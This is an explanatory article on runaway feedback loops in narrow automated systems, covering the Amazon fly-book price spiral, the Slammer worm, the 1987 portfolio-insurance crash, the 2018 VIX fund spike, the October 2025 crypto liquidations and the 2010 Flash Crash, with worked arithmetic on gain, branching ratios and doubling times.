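# Runaway feedback loops in automated systems without general intelligence

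## How a simple loop can run away

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output changes its later input. Most loops that engineers build are meant to keep something steady. A thermostat switches the heating off as a room warms, so any departure from the set temperature shrinks. Other loops amplify whatever passes through them. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, a faint noise comes out louder, goes back in and comes out louder again, until the amplifier reaches its limit. This kind of growth is called a *runaway*. Each pass makes the next one bigger until something runs out or someone intervenes. Runaways have occurred in share markets, in power grids and on the internet. The machines involved have mostly been *narrow systems*, which are programs or models that do one kind of task and have no general understanding of their surroundings.

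In April 2011 a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook about fruit flies. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers also offered new copies, and Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) lists their prices as $1,730,045.91 from profnath and $2,198,177.95 from bordeebook. A day later both were asking nearly $2.8 million. Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, began to track the page, and he explained in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that the prices followed two fixed rules. Once a day profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

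Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule looks stranger, since it guaranteed the higher price, and Eisen could only guess at the reason. The shop probably had no copy and relied on its good customer ratings to attract an order, which it would fill by buying the book elsewhere. A mark-up of 27 per cent would cover that purchase. The prices kept rising because each program reacted to the other's price. If a human rival had left a price at $100, bordeebook's program would have set its own at $127.06 and kept it there.

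### Gain and doubling time

The *gain* of a loop is how much bigger or smaller a disturbance is after one trip round it. Above 1 the disturbance grows, and below 1 it dies away. A trip round the booksellers' loop consisted of one undercut and one mark-up, so the gain was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268 per day. After n trips a starting value x(0) has become

x(n) = x(0) × gain^n

The formula closely matches the recorded prices. Two trips around the loop from bordeebook's price of $2,198,177.95 give $3,536,675, and Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57. Ten trips give a figure within $50 of the price's peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), Eisen began watching the price on 8 April, ten days before the peak.

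The *doubling time* is the time a growing disturbance takes to double. It equals the length of one trip multiplied by ln 2 / ln(gain), which here is 0.693 / 0.238, or about 2.9 days. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Climbing from $134.97 back to $23,698,655.93, an increase of about 175,600-fold, would take about 51 trips, or a little over seven weeks. Nobody recorded the starting prices of the new copies. If they were near $135, the two programs had been raising them since late February, and the price stayed under a million dollars for the first five weeks. The price gained more than nine-tenths of its final value in the last ten days.

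Whether the prices rose or fell depended only on whether the two multipliers had a product above or below 1. With profnath's rule unchanged, both prices would have risen for ever if bordeebook's mark-up was above about 0.17 per cent, and fallen if it was smaller. With a mark-up of 0.1 per cent, the product would have been 0.9993 and the price would have halved in a little under three years.

Some pricing loops change prices by a fixed amount instead of compounding. Book Riot describes rival companies in the cheap used-book trade whose programs keep undercutting one another by a penny. This feedback loop drives prices down, but each cut is a penny whether the book costs $5 or $500. The runaways that cause trouble usually multiply, so the size of each step depends on the size already reached.

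Growth normally ends when whatever it feeds on runs out, as when a fire runs out of fuel or an epidemic runs out of people to infect. The booksellers' loop had no such limit. No one had to buy the book for its price to rise, and a web page can display a number of any size, so the price became absurd before a person stepped in. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up to $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found a new copy at $976.98 two days later. Six rounds of repricing at the old rate would have raised $134.97 only to about $560, so somebody had probably changed a setting or entered a price by hand. By the time The Register published *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, profnath had dropped out, and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while another shop had a better one for $197.67.

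Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software, told CNN that a price ceiling would have prevented the affair, and called its absence "a very basic mistake". Sellers still use simple pricing programs. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) describe simple if-then rules as far more common in online selling than complex AI. For an experiment, they built a pricing dashboard modelled on commercial ones, which allowed only whole-number prices from 2 to 10. Users must choose whether the program goes to the maximum, goes to the minimum or keeps its current price when a rule calls for a price outside that range. For example, one program might always charge 1 more than its rival, while the rival always matches its price. If the first program is set to go to the maximum, the price climbs to 10 and stays there. If it is set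 to go to the minimum, the price climbs to 10, falls to 2 and starts climbing again.

### Triggers, cascades and branching ratios

The *trigger* of a runaway is the event that starts it, not the loop that keeps it going. For the fly book, the trigger was probably just the day both programs first had a new copy to price. The size of the trigger hardly mattered, since a starting price of $1 instead of $134.97 would have delayed the peak by only three weeks. The $23 million price had no cause of similar size because it came almost entirely from the gain.

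A *cascade* is a chain in which one component's failure or action sets off the next, and the links can be very different from one another. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay by a writer on AI risk, treats the repeating loop as a special case of the cascade, one so regular that its output feeds back in as input. Its example of the general case is farming, which led to writing.

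In most cascades, the number of further events that each event sets off varies by chance. A sale of shares may prompt no further sales, or one, or five. The average number that each event directly sets off is called the *branching ratio*, n. If n is below 1, one event leads on average to n others, those lead to n² more, and so on, for a total of n/(1 − n) further events. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) uses this sum to show that n is also the share of all events set off by earlier events rather than by outside news. Even with n below 1, a small failure can lead to many more, because the total grows steeply as n nears 1. An event leads on average to one more when n is 0.5, nine when it is 0.9, and ninety-nine when it is 0.99.

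*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) explains that a chain with n at or below 1 always dies out eventually, whereas a chain with n above 1 may explode but, unlike the booksellers' loop, need not. If each event sets off two others with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, the branching ratio is 1.2, yet two in three chains die out because their first few events happen to have no successors. A run of harmless incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system's branching ratio is below 1.

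A gain only slightly above 1 is enough for a loop to run away, as the first nuclear reactor shows. In that reactor, built at the University of Chicago, the gain was the neutron multiplication factor, the ratio of one generation of neutrons to the one before. By Yudkowsky's account, the factor was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. A quantity with a gain of 1.0006 takes about 1,155 rounds to double, so the average round must have lasted about a tenth of a second. The booksellers' loop had a far larger gain but took 2.9 days to double because its programs changed their prices only once a day.

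### Speed, saturation and the Slammer worm

A loop does its damage in the time between the trigger and the response. If the response takes a delay D and the disturbance has a doubling time T, the disturbance grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(D/T)

Halving the doubling time squares the factor by which a disturbance grows before anyone acts, so one that would have grown tenfold grows a hundredfold.

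Researchers measured the quantities in this formula for Slammer, or Sapphire, a computer worm that appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and each copy can then make more copies. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001.

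If an operator needs one minute to react, the formula gives growth of 2 per cent for Code Red in that time and a factor of 2^(60/8.5), or about 130, for Slammer. At Slammer's speed, small errors in the doubling time make a large difference, and the measured range of 7.5 to 9.5 seconds gives anything from 256-fold to 80-fold growth in that minute. If the operator needs an hour, Code Red has roughly tripled and Slammer has finished spreading.

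Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they regard as a lower bound. At one doubling every 8.5 seconds, infections would grow from a single machine to that number in 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds. The real spread was slower, taking up to ten minutes to reach 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, because of *saturation*, the decline in a loop's gain as it uses up what it needs to keep growing.

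The worm was running out of both uninfected machines and network capacity. As it spread, more of its copies reached machines that were already infected. If the gain is 2 per 8.5 seconds at the start, it falls to 1.5 once half the vulnerable machines are infected, because half of the new copies are wasted, and to 1.1 once nine-tenths are infected. The result is an S-shaped curve called logistic growth, which looks like exponential growth in its early stages. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the journal version of their study, reports that the logistic curve fits the data extremely well until the growth abruptly levels off. After about three minutes, the worm's own traffic had filled so many connections that it left less capacity for new copies.

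The formula soon gives impossible results if it ignores saturation. Five minutes of unchecked doubling would have produced about 42 billion infected machines, roughly ten times the number of addresses the internet had at the time. Any forecast that extends an early doubling time needs an estimate of the limit, which the early data rarely provide.

Slammer still caused harm after it saturated the network, because it used up bandwidth that everyone else needed. The worm carried no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic alone cut sites off from the internet. Moore and colleagues list cancelled flights, failed cash machines and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the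 spread, since almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. To hold the infection to 1 per cent of the 74,856 machines, a defender would have had to stop it about 80 seconds after the first machine was infected, so the researchers concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. Microsoft had issued a fix for the underlying weakness before it became public, and the machines' owners had months to install it before the worm appeared.

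Neither Slammer nor the booksellers' programs had any real understanding of what they were doing. They suggest that dangerous growth requires gain and speed but not understanding, though two cases cannot establish this. A person designed Slammer to spread, so some understanding went into its design even though none was at work while it ran. Neither bookseller intended to price a book at $23 million, but their loop was slow and hurt nobody. The harm from a given amount of growth also depends on what the growth affects, which could be a number on a web page or the connection to an emergency call centre. A stricter test needs cases in which nobody intended the growth and the losses were real, such as the crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour.

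### Growth in quantity and growth in capability

Some loops increase a quantity without improving the system that increases it. The booksellers' programs were no better at pricing books when the price reached $23 million than when it was $135. The last copy of Slammer was the same program as the first, and it achieved less because the network was full. Other loops make the system itself more capable, so it performs each pass better than the last. The standard example is self-improving AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought describes AI designing better software that enables more capable AI, which designs better software again.

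Reinvested savings grow at a fixed rate, while a system that improves its own ability to improve can grow at a rising one. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) begins with a man who buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 and plans to spend the $500 it pays him each year. This is not a loop, because he doesn't reinvest the income. If he reinvests it at the same rate, he has a loop with a gain of 1.05 a year. His savings double about every 14 years, and the rate stays at 5 per cent however rich he becomes. In a capability loop, by contrast, the doublings can get faster. Suppose the first takes eight months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Every doubling then falls within sixteen months of the start, whereas ten doublings at a fixed pace would take eighty months. No physical process can complete such a series, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether improvement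 will get easier or harder at each step. If it gets harder, the doublings take longer and growth slows.

The distinction also affects how far a safeguard can be trusted. A $200 ceiling on bordeebook's program would have stopped the spiral every time, because repeating the loop would never have given either program a way around it. In a capability loop, the system that reaches the limit on the fiftieth pass may be very different from the one the designer had in mind.

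## Automatic selling that drives down the price it sells at

Investors can usually wait for fallen shares to recover, but a rule or contract obliges some to sell once the price has dropped, whatever they think the shares are worth. Their sales lower the price further, which forces them or others to sell again. Unlike the booksellers' programs, which raised a price that nobody paid, forced sales are real trades on which people lose money.

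*Portfolio insurance*, which many American pension funds adopted in the 1980s, meant holding fewer shares and more cash as the market fell, to limit losses. Lenders also sell the holdings of investors who bought with borrowed money if a fall in value uses up too much of the collateral. Funds that promise a fixed multiple of a market's daily return have to trade after every move to maintain that multiple, so a fund that promises double the return has to sell after a fall.

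### How far a small fall can grow

The damage from forced sales depends on *price impact*, which is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. A seller in a hurry accepts the highest bid, then the next highest, and so on. A large sale barely moves the price when *liquidity* is high, because many buyers are waiting near the current price, but it lowers the price much more when liquidity is low.

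Suppose each 1 per cent fall forces sales that lower the price by a further g per cent, so that g is the gain of the loop. Bad news first lowers the price by s per cent. If g is below 1, the rounds of forced sales add up like the events in a cascade with a branching ratio below 1, and the total fall is

s + gs + g²s + … = s/(1 − g)

With g at 0.5, a 2 per cent fall leads to further falls of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 per cent and so on, for a total of 4 per cent. With g at 0.9, the total is 20 per cent and takes far longer to reach. After nine rounds of forced selling, the price has fallen only 13 per cent. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the fall stops only when the sellers run out of things to sell, new buyers arrive or someone changes the rule.

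The gain, g, is the amount of sales that a 1 per cent fall forces, multiplied by the price impact of each dollar sold. The trading rules determine only the forced sales. Suppose they require $100 million of sales for each 1 per cent fall, and $200 million of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent. Then g is 0.5. If some buyers withdraw and $111 million is enough to lower the price by 1 per cent, g rises to 0.9. Even though the trading rules are unchanged, the same 2 per cent shock now grows to a 20 per cent fall instead of a 4 per cent fall.

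In a real market, g rises during the fall as buyers withdraw and drops as the forced sellers run out of holdings. The formula shows how sensitive a market is, but it can't predict where a fall will end.

Loops of this kind are older than computers. In the late 1920s many Americans bought shares with money borrowed through their brokers. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) estimates that forced sales of these holdings came to $1.181 billion in the last week of October 1929, more than two and a half days' normal trading. The Dow Jones index fell by about 25 per cent. New York bankers formed a fund of about $750 million to buy shares, which reduced the price impact of each sale. Some brokers also cut the collateral they required from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, so borrowers had to sell less.

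### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, gives the fullest account of the 1987 crash. Firms that sold portfolio insurance used computer models to work out how much a client should hold in shares at each level of the market. Under a typical model, a firm would sell more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after the market fell 10 per cent. Most of the firms sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

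By October 1987, investors held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under such strategies. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former task force staff member says the firms had sold the idea to too many investors. One fund can sell in a falling market without moving the price much, but many funds following the same rule need equally many buyers.

Two pieces of news triggered the decline on Wednesday 14 October. The government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than the markets expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for company takeovers. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth $530 million that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By then the market had fallen about 10 per cent. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders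 could see the backlog and sold ahead of it, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

On Monday 19 October 1987, portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures, over 40 per cent of that market's volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. They also sold just under $2 billion of shares. Together, these sales made up about one-seventh of the $41 billion traded in the two markets. Traders who profit from price gaps bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. The Dow fell 22.6 per cent that day, and the main index future fell 29 per cent.

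Computers calculated what to sell. Advisers then passed the instructions to clients, clients decided whether to follow them, and brokers traded the futures on an exchange floor. One client had followed its adviser exactly from Wednesday to Friday, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. The task force estimated that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over these few days, while Kyle and Obizhaeva count $13.75 billion of actual sales from 15 to 20 October. Investors therefore made only about half to two-thirds of the required sales, but that was enough to overwhelm the market. A loop like this needs enough investors to follow a rule, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program places the order.

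New buyers ended the fall. On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and prices rose, then fell again as the insurers kept selling. The Dow gained 125 points in the 45 minutes after the futures exchange suspended trading, and lost almost 100 in the half hour after the exchange reopened. The lasting recovery began around 2 p.m., when large companies were announcing plans to buy back their own shares. By evening the announced buybacks totalled more than $6 billion. The Dow closed up 102 points, regaining a fifth of Monday's loss, but was still about 27 per cent lower than a week earlier.

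### Did portfolio insurance cause the crash?

Many economists doubted that selling by portfolio insurers caused the crash of 19 October 1987, and Kyle and Obizhaeva set out the objections. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, asked how the insurers' sales that day, which came to only 0.2 per cent of the value of the American stock market, could lower prices by 20 per cent. Brennan and Schwartz calculated that the sales should have had about a hundredth of the effect observed. Roll noted that markets around the world fell too, although the insurers had sold only in the United States. The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), argued that the "cascade theory" explained at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from the general fall rather than causing it.

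The dispute is mainly about price impact. The sceptics assume that selling 1 per cent of a market lowers its price by 1 per cent at most, so the insurers' $13.75 billion, or 0.63 per cent of the market, should have had little effect. Kyle and Obizhaeva instead estimate the impact from some 400,000 orders in individual shares, adjusting for the much faster pace of trading in the market as a whole. They get a fall of 16.8 per cent, about half of the Dow's 32 per cent fall at its lowest point. They reply to Roll that heavy selling in one market spreads to related ones.

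Their figure depends heavily on assuming that price impact grows in proportion to the size of the sale. If it grows with the square root, their own method gives a fall of only 1.3 per cent. The proportional version also predicts a 46 per cent fall for October 1929, nearly twice the actual fall, and only about an eighth of the actual fall in the crash of May 2010. Kyle had also worked for the task force. The calculation counters the objection that the sales were far too small to matter, but it can't establish how much of the fall the insurers caused. Tuesday's events also suggest that the insurers' sales mattered, since shares rose when the insurers could not sell futures and fell when they could. That evidence is uncertain too, because the halt in futures trading also hid the very low futures prices that had been frightening buyers of shares.

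In July 1987, three months before the crash, Leland told a congressional committee that a one-day fall of 100 points in the Dow, about 4 per cent, could require portfolio insurers to sell $4 billion. He expected the sales to take two or three days and regarded them as a small part of total trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that sales of this size would have lowered prices by slightly less than another 4 per cent, which puts g just below 1 before any other investors buy.

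### Volatility funds on 5 February 2018

On 5 February 2018 the same kind of loop drove prices up, because funds had to buy VIX futures after their price had risen. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the next month. Some funds offered double the daily change in these futures, while others offered the opposite of the change, so their investors made money while markets were calm. Both types have to buy futures after a rise, so their trades don't offset each other.

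A doubling fund with $200 million in assets holds $400 million of futures. If the futures rise by 10 per cent, its assets grow to $240 million and its futures to $440 million. It now needs $480 million of futures, so it buys $40 million more. An inverse fund with $200 million in assets bets $200 million against the futures. After the same rise, its assets fall to $180 million and its bet grows to $220 million, so it must also buy back $40 million of futures.

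The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, reconstructed the day in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). Share prices had been falling since strong American wage figures on 2 February, and the VIX was rising. Both types of fund adjusted their holdings just before 16:15, when they published their value for the day. Other traders knew this and began bidding up the futures around 15:30. The higher price meant the funds had to buy more. At 16:08, trading reached 115,862 contracts in one minute, roughly a quarter of the market, although the main funds had held only about $4 billion in assets at the end of 2017.

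The VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash. Dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds hedged by selling share-index futures, which put further pressure on share prices. The S&P 500 fell about 4 per cent that day. Claudio Borio of the BIS compared the episode to the role of portfolio insurance in 1987 (Central Bank News, 2018).

The funds no longer needed to buy once they had reset their holdings for the day. XIV, an inverse fund, lost 84 per cent of its value. Its terms allowed the issuer to close it after an 80 per cent loss, and the issuer did, so investors could not wait for markets to calm down and recover their money.

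The BIS calls the funds' trading a key factor in the VIX spike, mainly because the index rose much further than models of expected volatility could explain. In a Bank of England staff blog post, *Is the tail wagging the dog*, Maizels (2018) adds that volatility in interest rates and currencies moved much less, as expected if the cause lay inside the VIX market. Maizels links only some of the VIX's rise to the funds. The funds' effect on share prices is harder to judge because the fall in share prices both helped start the loop and resulted from it.

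### Crypto liquidations in October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges use software to force sales, often before the owner can react. Most of the borrowing is in *perpetual futures*, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 worth of contracts. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange *liquidates* the position, forcibly selling it, after a 9 per cent fall. If the price drops so quickly that the exchange can sell only at 12 per cent down, the account ends up $200 short. If such shortfalls exceed its reserves, the exchange covers them by closing other traders' profitable positions, a procedure called *auto-deleveraging*.

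On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports, and crypto prices fell along with shares. *Where does the criticality live* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that exchanges then liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* describes how a fall in one coin could spread to others. Some traders backed all their positions with a single pool of collateral, so losses on their weakest coin could force the sale of everything else.

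The total value of the liquidations is uncertain. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the BIS, treats $19 billion as a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second, as Proof of Talk explains. The data company Amberdata counted only $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70 per cent of it in 40 minutes. The value of all open perpetual futures on major exchanges fell from $217 billion to $123 billion, according to CoinDesk Data figures in Cryptonewz's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto*. The $19 billion is about 9 per cent of the starting figure. The rest of the drop must come from lower prices, positions that traders closed themselves and liquidations that exchanges did not report.

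One exchange, Hyperliquid, publishes every trade, so its records allow a direct estimate of g. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) estimates the two quantities that make up g. The table converts the results into the units used above.

| Time on 10 October (UTC) | Sales forced by a 1% fall | Price fall from $10 million of forced sales | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:50–21:20 | $58.7 million | 0.03% | 0.20 |
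| 21:20–22:10 | $6.8 million | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | $0.13 million | 2.4% | 0.03 |

Price impact rose about seventyfold as buyers withdrew, but the positions left to liquidate ran out even faster. g peaked at about 0.2, so the loop added roughly a quarter to the original fall. The crash on this exchange was mostly a large shock that hit many indebted traders at once. Of the forced sales that reached the market, 88 per cent came in the first half hour.

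The loop across all exchanges may have been much stronger than the one measured on Hyperliquid, which held only about $14 billion of the $217 billion in open contracts. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower prices and set off liquidations on other exchanges, but Garcia Seuma did not measure this effect. Hyperliquid's backstop fund also absorbed 63 per cent of its forced sales by value, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Positions that the fund absorbs do not push down the market price, so Garcia Seuma predicts a higher g on exchanges without such a fund.

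The forced selling faded as the vulnerable positions disappeared, and prices partly recovered. Traders whose positions the exchanges had already closed did not benefit from the recovery. Some traders who had bet on a fall lost out too. By Chitra's count, Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging to close about $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports a total of $2.05 billion for the day, including one wave of $387 million. Chitra estimates that the procedure took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than was needed to cover the shortfall. At the end of November, the value of open contracts on Hyperliquid was still down by nearly half, while the value on Binance, a larger exchange, had returned to its earlier level.

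## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the short crashes since

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points at its worst and closed 348 points down. The plunge came partway through the largest sale of the day, in which a mutual fund company used a program to sell share-index futures to protect its shares against a fall. The company was under no pressure to sell quickly, but the program finished in about 20 minutes.

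The staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares, investigated together and published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). The summary reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) describes two crises, the first in index futures and the second in individual shares.

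### A program that followed volume

Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent, and buyers were becoming scarce in the E-mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index. The bids waiting in that market had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 the program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that used up the order. Many people blamed the fund company Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. In the previous twelve months, investors had made only two one-day sales of E-minis as large. One was by the same company, which had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and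 time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale had taken more than five hours to sell.

The first buyers were probably *high-frequency traders* and other intermediaries. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often and react in fractions of a second. They and the other intermediaries make money by buying and reselling, so they avoid holding much for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the high-frequency traders' combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before it. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price of the E-mini fell by 3 per cent. Traders who exploit price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, so share prices fell too, as they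 had in 1987.

High-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds. By 2:45:28 there were bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the fund company's program still had about 40,000 to sell.

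At that moment a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to move the price by more than 6 index points, or roughly 0.6 per cent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price steadied. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been before the plunge.

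### How resale sped up the seller

Selling a fixed share of volume makes sense when volume reflects demand, because a busy market can usually absorb more. The rule fails when the same contracts change hands again and again. Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute. At first the program sells 9 per cent of that, or 1,800. If its buyers keep those contracts, the program's sales add little to the volume, and its pace settles at about 1,980 contracts a minute.

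Now suppose high-frequency traders resell so quickly that each contract from the program changes hands eight times within a minute. The first 1,800 contracts add 14,400 to the volume, for a total of 34,400, so the program sells 3,096 in the next minute. Those sales raise the volume to about 44,800, and the program sells about 4,030. Its selling rate has more than doubled in two minutes, even though other investors are trading no more than before.

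If each contract changes hands k times, the gain of this loop is 0.09k. When k is 8, the gain is 0.72, and the program's pace levels off at 1,800/(1 − 0.72), or about 6,400 contracts a minute. When k is above 11.1, the gain is above 1, and the pace keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or the intermediaries slow down.

The official summary gives no estimate of k, but it says the program responded to rising volume by selling faster. The 27,000 contracts that high-frequency traders exchanged in 14 seconds would have let the program sell up to about 2,400 more in the following minute, although those traders had bought only 200 on net. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, or about 6,700 a minute.

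Prices were therefore rising while the program sold at its fastest, so it is hard to blame the fall on the program alone. The return of buyers affected prices more than the program's pace did. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings that day sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Even if the first figure includes all of the program's sales, other investors accounted for more than half of it.

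### Safety pauses that removed the buyers

The second crisis began at about 2:45, just before the futures market began to recover. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had set their programs to pause when prices moved beyond a certain limit, so that staff could check what was happening. The fall in the futures market triggered many of these pauses at once. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed a large part of the market's buyers.

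Staff at these firms then had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading. They did not know whether the prices were real or the result of bad data, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some trades. If a firm bought a share for $10 and resold it for $20, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold a share it did not own. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Others went back to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

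At the same time, dealers that usually filled small investors' orders themselves began sending most of them to the exchanges, which added to the sell orders there. Many of those investors had also left *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell automatically if a share fell to a certain price, so falling prices led to more selling. Where no serious bids remained, orders were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices far from the market price that market makers post because they must always quote a price. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

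Between 2:40 and 3:00 about 2 billion shares changed hands, over 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 level. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, agreed to cancel those trades. An investor whose $40 share had sold for $15 got it back, but one whose share had sold for $17 did not. Many firms later told the regulators that the process was not transparent, and uncertainty about future cancellations could discourage them from buying in a crash.

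### Competing explanations of the crash

The fund company's sale would account for only about an eighth of the 2010 fall under Kyle and Obizhaeva's price-impact formula. If the formula is even roughly right, something amplified the sale's effect. Researchers disagree about what it was, and especially about the role of high-frequency traders.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed accounts as intermediaries if, on the three days before the crash, they traded actively but held little during the day and ended it with holdings close to where they had started. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, market makers. The two groups' combined holdings never passed 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund company's order, so they could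 not have absorbed the sale even if they had all kept trading normally.

The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. They found that the relationship changed for market makers during the crash, but found no significant change for high-frequency traders. This is evidence against the idea that high-frequency traders panicked or fled, but the price fell for only about 13 minutes, so the researchers could have missed a moderate change. The regulators' staffs drew on an early version of this study, so the official account is only partly independent of it.

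High-frequency traders could have made the crash worse even without changing how they traded. They often took the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved. From 3 to 5 May they made 34 per cent of all purchases that accepted a seller's waiting offer, but their share was 58 per cent for the last 100 contracts sold before a price rise. They did much the same with buyers' bids before a price fall. This has little effect when bids are plentiful, but when bids are scarce it removes some of the few that remain. On 6 May the high-frequency traders sold their 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the market makers kept theirs until after it.

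Evidence from Paris is less favourable to high-frequency traders. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) reports 148 brief crashes in 37 large French shares during 2013. In a typical example, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35 per cent in 15 minutes and then partly recovered. During these crashes, high-frequency traders used up the available bids, while slower traders bought at the lower prices. Most crashes began with trading by investment banks' high-speed desks and their clients. Market makers, whom the exchange paid to supply bids and offers, then made the falls worse, especially when several shares fell together.

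Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. The high-speed desks of investment banks made 61 per cent of the trades in the Paris data. The French regulator classed them as high-frequency mainly because they cancelled orders quickly, even though many built up larger positions than a typical intermediary. Some would not have counted as high-frequency traders under the definition Kirilenko and colleagues used, which required small holdings. The Paris study also covers many small crashes in single shares, while the Chicago study covers one very large crash in an index future.

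A different explanation is that trading between markets broke down, as Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). Normally, traders who exploit price gaps buy from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in others, which connects the seller to buyers everywhere (Menkveld, 2017). If those traders stop, the seller has to rely on the bids in a single market, and the price there falls much further.

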